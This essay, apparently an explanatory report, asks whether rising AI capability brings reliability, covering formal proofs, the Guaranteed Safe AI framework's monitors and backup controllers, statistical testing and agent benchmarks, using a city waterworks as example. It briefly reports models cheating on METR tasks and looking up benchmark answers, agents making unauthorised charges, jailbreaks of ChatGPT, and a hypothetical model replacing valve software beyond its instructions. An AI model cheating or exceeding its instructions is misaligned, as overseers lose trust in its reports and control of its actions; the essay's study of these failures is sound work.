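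In October 2026 AI models refuted both hypotheses. OpenAI announced a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, with a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, whose core an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

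2^(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction that multiplies n eventually shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2^100 variables.

The new algorithm changes almost nothing for practical verification. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions). The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning. The new algorithm also offers no improvement for some other NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities,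 because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The refutation has more effect on arguments about what capability cannot do. Anyone who had cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a permanent barrier to faster checking would have been relying on a false statement. Results that assumed it have lost their support, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true. But AI has also made some conjectured limits firmer. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture that same October. This conjecture, which Fortnow had listed in the same sentence in 2016, implies that even slightly better approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are NP-hard to find.

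P versus NP is still open. OpenAI's hundreds of new results didn't include a solution, which Aaronson says in another post, *The Mathocalypse*, was "surely not for lack of trying". Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. A reader of his blog objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, and it is hard to be confident about what that would produce.

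Settling whether P = NP could change little for engineers. If P = NP, the algorithm that shows it might be too slow to use, and if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers would still work as well as they do now. A fast algorithm for NP problems would find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, including theorems about software. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that AI models already find proofs of his theorems, sooner than he expected, and that he is running out of real problems that still need P = NP.

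## Specifications, physical models and tests

Even if a computer could find every reasonably short proof, the city would have to state what it wants from its water supply, and a proof about the water would need premises about how pumps, pipes and chlorine behave. Neither the requirements nor the premises come from the axioms of mathematics. Where no proof is available, the city has to estimate how often the system will fail, which requires records of the system running.

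### What the proof for a Mars lander left out

Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked the lander's software with a verification tool called PropCheck, to make sure that bugs in the code would not cause a malfunction. Dickson uses this case in his 2024 critique to show how little such a guarantee covers. The guarantee applied only to the program's internal design. Nobody had proved that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that the program would keep running if a transistor failed.

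His general point is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical systems such as a waterworks. The theorem about the chlorine safeguard proves that a number in a computer never exceeds 4. If a worn valve delivers twice what the software requests, a request for 4 milligrams per litre will put 8 in the water, and the theorem will still be true.

Engineers can extend the proof to include the valve. If they lower the cap to 3, the real dose stays below 4 as long as the valve never delivers more than 30% too much, since 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. This proof is trivial, but establishing the 30% limit is difficult because somebody has to measure valves and find out how they age.

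Omohundro replied that the laws of physics are already known well enough. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience. The argument covers energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than ten. One commenter doubted that this helps. Physicists use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, chosen partly by observing how the material behaves. The commenter thought that someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Another thought that an ideal computer could at least calculate the freezing point.

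A more capable AI could probably derive far more from basic physics than people can, so Omohundro may be right about the laws. But the same laws apply to new and worn valves, so the AI couldn't tell from the laws alone whether a particular valve is worn.

He made a stronger point when he said that proving something about a physical system does not require simulating it. His example was a weight that moves back and forth on a spring, following the equation

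m d²x/dt² = −kx,

where m is the weight's mass, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. Without friction, the total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where v is the speed. So x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving, and nobody has to calculate its path.

The city can reason in the same way about chlorine, because a tank cannot release more than it holds. If the tank contains 40 kilograms and the reservoir 10 million litres, the average concentration in the reservoir cannot rise by more than 4 milligrams per litre, whatever the software does. This is a guarantee about the physical world. But if workers have drained the reservoir to a tenth of that volume for cleaning, the same tank could raise the concentration by 40 milligrams per litre.

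Modellers call facts like the water level initial conditions, and Dickson argues that collecting them can be the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct its errors by hand. Dickson infers that nobody will soon have the data to simulate how a person responds to a new virus or a misleading message.

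### Harms that are hard to specify

Dickson also argues that the most serious dangers from AI are too complex to model. To know exactly what a new virus would do to people, he writes, we would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. One of the most advanced cell simulations, from 2022, covered a single, deliberately minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. He thinks misinformation may be even harder to model, because nobody knows in advance who will read a chatbot's answer, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

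A commenter who favours software with built-in proofs gave an example of their limits. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that it never sends a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet would require the code of every system the program might reach. The specification would also have to cover kinds of damage that nobody has thought of. A requirement that the program affect nothing at all is easy to specify, but no useful program could meet it.

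This matters as soon as the waterworks AI does more than move valves. If it also orders chemicals online, the city will want it not to break anything elsewhere. Given the code, a more capable AI could find many more database bugs than people can. But it could not examine servers it has no access to, and it would also need to know which effects the servers' owners would object to.

### Matching the proof to the machine

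Even a perfect proof about a design does not show that the machine in the pump house follows that design. Dickson points out that a buyer would have to check for hidden back doors, manufacturing defects and wiring that differs from the plans. A thorough inspection could mean taking the machine apart, and the design documents inspectors need could also help an attacker. He concludes that such proofs require continuous physical inspection.

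He added that users have no way to know whether a proof about a chatbot applies to the system they are connected to. That part of the argument is now dated, because it is becoming possible to prove cryptographically which model produced an answer. For physical machines, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. An operator could then confirm that nobody had opened a pump controller since it left the factory by checking that it still had its keys. This check would not reveal a fault that was present when the controller left the factory, or a valve that has corroded since, so Dickson's conclusion still seems right for most of the waterworks.

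### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

The fullest answer to these difficulties is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose authors include Omohundro, Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its framework has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a proof that violations never happen or an upper limit on their probability.

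The world model, the specification and the verifier each come in grades. The world model can be a trained simulator that nobody understands, a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, or a model proved to follow from the laws of physics. At the top grade, no world model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. The lower grades of verifier are kinds of testing, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask for at least a known limit on how much the tests leave uncovered. The chlorine safeguard reaches the top grade for world models only because its specification concerns a number and not the water, so its theorem holds whatever happens in the surroundings.

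Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specifications too, for example by finding cases where two proposed versions conflict. Suppose a council is choosing between two drought rules, one that gives homes priority for water and one that gives the fire service priority. An AI could show the council a plausible dry week in which the rules lead to different results. The council would then understand the choice much better, but would still have to make it.

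They also give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

The formula for small error rates also applies to errors in the model. If ε is one in a million per minute, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.86% for one day but only 7% for five years. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. Verifying one day at a time, as the framework allows, does not by itself improve the five-year figure. It helps if someone finds and corrects the model's errors between verifications, or if the system switches to something safer when errors appear.

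*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the framework, mainly answers Dickson by arguing that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong, a property called *sound overapproximation*. For the reservoir, the model only needs to establish that the volume is at least 10 million litres, which a simple float switch could confirm. The reply also describes Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Because that approximation had no proven limit on its error, the example shows that rough models can be useful but does not show that they are sound.

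A vague model of human behaviour can also make a safety requirement too hard to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid predicting what people will do by listing everything each person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This could work for an operator with ten buttons. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would do the same for human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If the list includes every way a person might react to a message, hardly any message will meet the requirement.

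Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework shifts the problem without solving it, because someone must then show that the world model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept much of this, but they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is a fair defence against rival approaches, but stating the assumptions does not make them easier to establish.

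They also argue, more boldly, that an AI could carry out complicated plans to harm people only if it could predict the world accurately, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. This would support the view that capability is enough, except that an attacker needs to predict only what happens under one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong. The attacker's model might also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

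Some defenders say that Dickson attacks broader claims than the framework makes. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the framework doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. A commenter similarly said that blocking listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. Both are right about parts of the paper, but Dickson's objections are much stronger against its proposals for a system that would judge whether any given DNA sequence is too risky to make and another that would stabilise the climate.

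In case the model fails, the framework adds a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller that takes over if they differ. In one version, the verifier checks only that the advanced controller's next few actions leave the system in a state from which the backup could recover. At the waterworks, this would mean proving every minute that a simple controller could still bring the chlorine back to normal, which is far easier than proving that the AI's policy is good for five years. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This objection is mostly to the word "guarantee", since the guarantee was always conditional on the model being accurate.

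So far, work on proofs has produced more results than work on modelling. Dalrymple led a programme to develop these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled plans to fund specialised AI for the framework because general models were improving so fast that it expected them to gain many of the required abilities anyway. It also broadened the programme from the control of physical systems to a general toolkit for proofs. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections of water systems and power grids.

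This supports the view that greater capability will supply the proofs. Dalrymple attributed the change of direction to the need for earlier results and the faster feedback in information technology, so the change isn't evidence that physical modelling had failed. But the programme's main test of the framework will now probably be on software, where Dickson already expected it to work.

### What a clean record proves

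Where nobody can prove a system safe, the city can run it and count failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the assumption that a program fails on each input with the same probability p. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

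e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3.

After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A single failure in those trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The 95% upper confidence limit from that record is about three failures per million miles. A car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without any.

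Aviation shows how demanding such tests become. For each critical system in a civil airliner, regulators require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10^9) hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this figure as reasonable, since it would still leave roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Showing it with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure:

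| Copies running at once | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years |
| 1,000 | 342 years |
| 1 million | 125 days |

Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the testing by much, because common bugs show up first and the rest are increasingly rare. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet an aviation-style target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so a cautious engineer would restart the count after each fix.

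They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer already believes and updates it with the evidence. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After one clean year at the waterworks, the chance of five more would be one in six. The city would need 495 clean years to raise that chance to 99%.

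An observer who already has good reason to trust the system needs less evidence. In principle, a very capable AI might provide such reasons, but Littlewood and Strigini show that they would have to be very strong. To be confident after only a thousand hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours between failures, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins. A designer's good record provides limited assurance. If all ten earlier systems from the same process met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will do so is 11/12.

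### When copies and past conditions count

A million copies of an AI controller would cost little, which makes the 125-day test attractive. The copies can all run identical software, because the test measures how often that software fails, but they need to face different situations. If every copy receives the same recorded sensor data, the city is repeating one test a million times.

Partial overlap between copies' failures also reduces the evidence they provide. A million copies whose failures have a correlation of just 0.01 provide about as much evidence as 100 independent copies, according to the formula used to calculate that nine language models were worth about two independent voters. Demonstrating the aviation figure with those million copies would take more than 3,000 years.

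Running many copies side by side also misses anything that takes longer than the test to develop. If a counter in the software overflows after 200 days, a million copies started together can pass a 125-day test and then all fail on day 200. The test would also miss most of the year's seasons and the slow drift of a system that keeps learning.

Test results also hold only if later use resembles the test, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. Sometimes the system itself changes the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would undermine a safety record from earlier years. The assumption fails altogether when an attacker looks for inputs that the tests missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing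 it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of the release.

### How far capability can replace data

Simulation is the obvious way to save time. Showing an error rate below one in 100 million would take 570 years at the plant, but a simulator that handles 1,000 decisions a second would make the 300 million decisions needed in three and a half days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap computers have made very long tests feasible since their first paper. They write that the doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides whether each answer was right.

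Suppose the simulator is accurate except that it omits situations that make up one minute in a million at the real plant. The controller might fail in all of them, so a perfect record in simulation cannot establish an error rate below about one per million minutes. At that rate, the controller would have only a 7% chance of running for five years without an error. More simulation would not change that figure. A more capable AI could build a better simulator and might well think of situations that people forgot, but it would need observations of the plant to find out how much was still missing.

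Theory has sometimes replaced much trial and error. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This precedent supports the expectation that greater capability will reduce the need for tests. But bridge engineers can also allow for what they don't know by making a beam thicker than necessary. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks such a margin, because it tends to fail on odd combinations of events rather than under heavier loads.

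Knowledge can also show where testing is needed. Suppose the AI proves that its controller makes no serious error unless a sensor fault coincides with a surge in flow, and records show that the two coincide in one minute out of 10,000. The city then has to show only that the controller fails in fewer than one in 10,000 of those minutes, which takes 30,000 trials instead of 300 million. Greater capability makes such proofs easier to find, which may be its most useful contribution to testing. The reduction in trials depends on the one-in-10,000 figure from the plant's records and on test conditions that resemble real surges.

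Tests of language models can help predict failures in deployment as well as count failures in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies the probability that a given query will produce some harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if the model behaves well when somebody tries the query once. The method takes the highest of these probabilities in a test set and uses extreme value statistics to predict how high the probabilities will get when millions of people use the model. Suppose the highest probability is one in a billion among 100 queries, one in 100 million among 1,000, and one in 10 million among 10,000. If it keeps growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries, it will reach about one in 1,000 among 100 million queries.

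Such a forecast assumes that the test queries resemble real ones and that the pattern continues beyond the data. The paper suggests tracking the highest probability during use, so that developers can correct the forecast as evidence arrives. Developers can also search directly for inputs that cause failures, and a more capable AI would surely do this better. But a search can find failures too rare to matter or cover the wrong inputs, so the city cannot infer a failure rate from a search that finds nothing.

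Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that better statistics could not solve the problem because there was too little evidence. They accepted that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but thought no such programs existed yet. The verified software of 2026 makes that part of their paper look dated, but their warning about the gap between a formal description and the real world has held up much better.

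A city can avoid part of the difficulty by requiring less reliability from any one component. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should keep the number of interacting parts low and their failures simple enough to analyse. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Testers can establish that rate with 30,000 realistic trials. Suppose the waterworks AI made a serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions, and a mechanical cut-off with a float and a spring failed to stop fewer than one in 10,000 of those errors. The combined failure rate would then be below one in 100 million, and the city would not have to demonstrate that rate for either part alone. The two would have to fail independently, which is much easier to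 believe of an AI and a mechanical cut-off than of two programs.

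## Whether measured reliability has risen with capability

A mechanical cut-off makes the waterworks safe enough only if the AI used with it gets fewer than one decision in 10,000 wrong. If the trend claim is right, the city can get such an AI by waiting, because each more capable generation will also be more reliable without separate effort. Several groups of researchers have measured enough generations of models to test this claim.

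### Twelve measures on two benchmarks

The broadest test is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues. It studied AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser. The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

Each agent attempted two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Of its 50 tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so the researchers used only the other 26.

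The agents attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made about one tool call in five run into a fault such as a time-out. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and had another language model judge how often it broke the rules and how much harm that could do. This gave them twelve measures in four groups:

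| Group | What the researchers measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, same cost | Little |
| Robustness | Performance despite tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Faults and formats now cause few problems; rewording still hurts some models |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Calibration is clearly better; discrimination is better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
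| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severe the violations are | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

*Calibration* is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and *discrimination* is how well its confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that diagnoses 100 faulty pumps with 80% confidence each time and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated, but operators can't tell from its confidence which 20 diagnoses are wrong. For most models tested on τ-bench, excluding the tasks the agent was least confident about hardly raised the success rate on the rest. It rose modestly only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

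Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents were also more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. An agent that sometimes charges a customer before checking the stock, and sometimes afterwards, may complete every sale, but if it is interrupted halfway, the customer may or may not have been charged.

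Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into a single reliability score and report safety separately. On GAIA, accuracy (the share of tasks completed correctly) rose by about 0.21 a year while the reliability score rose by about 0.03, according to *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a summary of the preprint by the software company causaLens. In *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, Kahn (2026) reports that reliability improved at half the rate of accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh the rate on a customer service benchmark. He seems to have swapped the two benchmarks, since Rabanser and colleagues found the weaker gains on GAIA.

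The final results show the same pattern. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. The four models added for the final version were all noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its reliability as 0.89 on τ-bench but only 0.79 on GAIA.

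### Why the reliability score rises so slowly

Part of the explanation is the way the researchers designed the score. They wanted to measure reliability independently of accuracy, so their measure of outcome consistency asks only whether an agent gets the same result every time, good or bad. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, it scores

(2p − 1)².

An agent that always fails scores 1 for outcome consistency, while an improved version that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, though it is more useful. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9% of answers right) and the most accurate (79.2%) both score 0.84 on this measure. Another agent, with 25.7% accuracy, has a higher overall reliability score than GPT-5.5.

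The city wants a system that consistently does what it requires, and by that standard an agent that goes from always failing to often succeeding has become more reliable. The Princeton score therefore understates the progress the city cares about. The score does measure whether an imperfect agent fails predictably, which is useful because the city can give tasks to people if the agent always fails on the same ones, but not if the failures change from day to day.

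Comparing yearly slopes also makes the gap look larger than it is. Between the tracker's lowest and highest figures, the share of tasks that agents fail drops from 83.3% to 20%, a factor of about four. The shortfall from a perfect reliability score drops from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of a little over two. By this comparison, reliability still lags, but by much less than seven to one.

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency also mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the five results were not unanimous, so its consistency scores were too low. The researchers corrected the formula after four readers pointed this out. They also found that their agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file on the same computer and on websites, which some agents visited to look them up. If newer agents were better at finding the answers, the preprint's accuracy slope was too steep. The researchers have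 since removed the answers from the file and blocked common websites that host them, and they report that the general trend holds.

In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong, noting first that the choice of measures is partly subjective. Reliability could also be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their data reaches 100% reliability in three years. They reject this projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. If going from 90% to 99% took two years, reaching 99.9% would then take two more, and 99.999% another four. Their expectation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because the scores stop at 0.87. The paper also covers only two benchmarks, with one version of the surrounding software for each.

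Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that reliability is redundant, since a model that is always right is automatically consistent. They agree that this is true of a perfect model but consider it "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Harder benchmarks matter less for a fixed job such as running a city's waterworks, which will be about as difficult in 2030 as it is now. If models keep improving at such a job, they could become nearly perfect at it while still failing the newest tests. The data do not show how close to perfect they would get.

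### How long a task agents can finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research nonprofit METR updates with new models, provides evidence about absolute success rates. METR gives each AI agent more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length, and uses it to estimate the task lengths at which the agent would succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

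Toby Ord's original model predicts how these lengths should be related. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, and h is the length it completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h).

If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and its success rate on tasks of length t is 0.5^(t/h), then it would succeed 80% of the time at a length of about h/3.1 and 99% of the time at about h/69. An agent that completed five-hour tasks half the time would therefore reach 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

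Newer data do not fit this model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both lengths for recent models from METR's data file:

| Model | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
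| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

A constant failure rate would make every ratio 3.1. The actual ratios are all higher, which fits Ord's later view that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. But some of these figures are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% length of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, runs from about 5 to 61 hours.

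Differences between tasks may explain much of the falling failure rate. METR reports that on tasks of roughly GPT-5's 50% length, about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent still on track after an hour is probably working on a task it can do, so its chance of failing in the next minute is lower than at the start. A city could use such an agent safely if it knew in advance which tasks the agent would always complete. That would require good discrimination, which has barely improved on GAIA.

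The higher ratios suggest that models reach 99% success only on shorter tasks than Ord's constant-rate formula predicts. For Claude Opus 4.5, that formula gives a 99% length of 4.3 minutes, while a curve of the type METR fits, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% lengths, gives about 46 seconds. Nobody has measured the true figure. METR explains that measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and that the results would depend heavily on its methods and on any broken tasks.

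METR (2026) estimates that the 50% task length has doubled about every 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with every 197 days over the whole period it covers. The 80% length has followed a very similar trend, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. For cybersecurity, PulseAugur's *Frontier models double reliability every 4.7 months, pushing benchmark limits* quotes a February 2026 estimate that the 80% length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The headline is misleading because task length doubled while reliability was held at 80%.

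If these trends continue at 130 days per doubling, Ord's constant-rate formula implies that successors to an agent that completes day-long tasks half the time today will complete them 99% of the time in a little over two years. Using the curve that gives 46 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5, the wait is about three years. Ord's original estimate was about four years, based on slower growth.

So reliability has risen with capability on tasks that stay the same, at least in this kind of work. But the ratio between the two lengths shows no sign of shrinking, so an agent working at the limit of its ability is as unreliable as earlier agents were at theirs. People who give each new model longer tasks will therefore see little improvement. A city that keeps its AI on the same job, such as running a waterworks, should see considerable improvement if that job resembles METR's tasks. METR warns that its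 tasks are "cleaner" than most real work and that agents do worse on messier ones.

The measurements also become harder to trust as models improve. METR treats lengths above 16 hours as unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite are that long, according to Metavert. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its 50% length could be about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270, depending on whether METR counted the cheating runs as failures, ignored them or counted them as successes. METR considers none of these three estimates robust. The city would have to count cheating as failure, because faking a chlorine reading does not make the water safe.

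### Do more capable models fail more randomly?

How the city should guard against errors depends on whether they repeat. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into *bias*, the part that stays the same from run to run, and *variance*, the part that changes. For squared errors,

average error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right chlorine dose is 2 milligrams per litre. A system that always orders 3 has only bias, while one that orders 1 or 3 with equal probability has only variance. Both have an average squared error of 1, but averaging many runs would fix only the second system. The paper calls variance's share of the total error *incoherence*.

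In every task and model measured, failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned or acted for longer. The effect of scale depended on the experiment. Larger models tended to fail more systematically on easy questions, but on hard ones their errors were often at least as incoherent as those of smaller models. In another experiment, networks of different sizes were trained to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the minimum of a function, and the larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance.

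Incoherence can rise while total error falls. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, total error drops from 8 to 3, but incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. The finding therefore doesn't refute the trend claim, but it does suggest that scale alone won't make a model act the same way every time.

The finding by Hägele and colleagues is partly encouraging for redundancy, since voting works best on errors that vary. It is compatible with the finding by Kim and colleagues that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, because Kim and colleagues compared different models, while Hägele and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same one. A model may become more erratic on hard problems and still, when it settles on a wrong answer, choose the same one as other models. Voting also requires time to run the system repeatedly before acting, which a dosing decision allows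 but a long negotiation with a chemical supplier may not.

Whether an AI's errors are independent or repeated matters for easy tasks too. Suppose an AI reads pressure gauges correctly 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, it reads a gauge correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time, but the majority of the five readings is wrong only about once in 4,000 times. If it instead always misreads the same three gauges in every hundred, taking the majority reading does not help, but the operators can find those three gauges by checking the AI's readings against their own, and replace them.

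### Superhuman play that a weak opponent can beat

Go provides the clearest case of great capability without reliability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. Although amateurs could beat their attacker, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

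The most effective attack makes KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evidently misjudges the danger to a group in this shape and reacts too late to save it. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Letting KataGo search further ahead before each move made the attack succeed less often but did not stop it entirely.

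In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to repair the weakness with three defences: training KataGo on hand-designed positions that showed the attack, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with variations on the same ring.

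Go should have been a favourable case for the trend claim, because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of practice games, and the program trains against an opponent from the beginning. Yet KataGo's record against ordinary opponents, however long, would not have revealed its weakness. Such weaknesses could matter in water systems too, because people attack them and because an accident can produce a rare combination of conditions without any attacker. A defender could reply that KataGo loses only to someone searching for its weaknesses, which is a fair point about floods and worn valves.

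### Models that outsiders never test

Outside researchers mostly test models that companies have chosen to release, which affects how to read their measurements. Suppose a developer trains two new models, both more capable than its last one. Its own tests show that one of them goes beyond its instructions more often than the last model did. For example, when told to report on a valve, it also replaces the valve's control software. The developer therefore releases only the other model.

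The model held back was more capable but less dependable than its predecessor. It would count against the claim that reliability rises with capability, but it would not appear in any outsider's data. If companies hold back models that break too many rules, violations will fall from one released model to the next even if training alone did not reduce them. This selection may account for some of the safety improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found.

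### If reliability follows once developers train for it

The best case for optimism is the fall in absolute error rates. METR's figures imply that Claude Opus 4.5 fails on about 23% of tasks that take a human expert an hour, and that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is five months newer, fails on about 9%. If task lengths kept doubling every 130 days and the curve kept its shape, the failure rate on hour-long tasks would reach one in a thousand in about three more years. The last part of that projection goes far beyond the data, but the improvement so far is real and large enough to matter to users.

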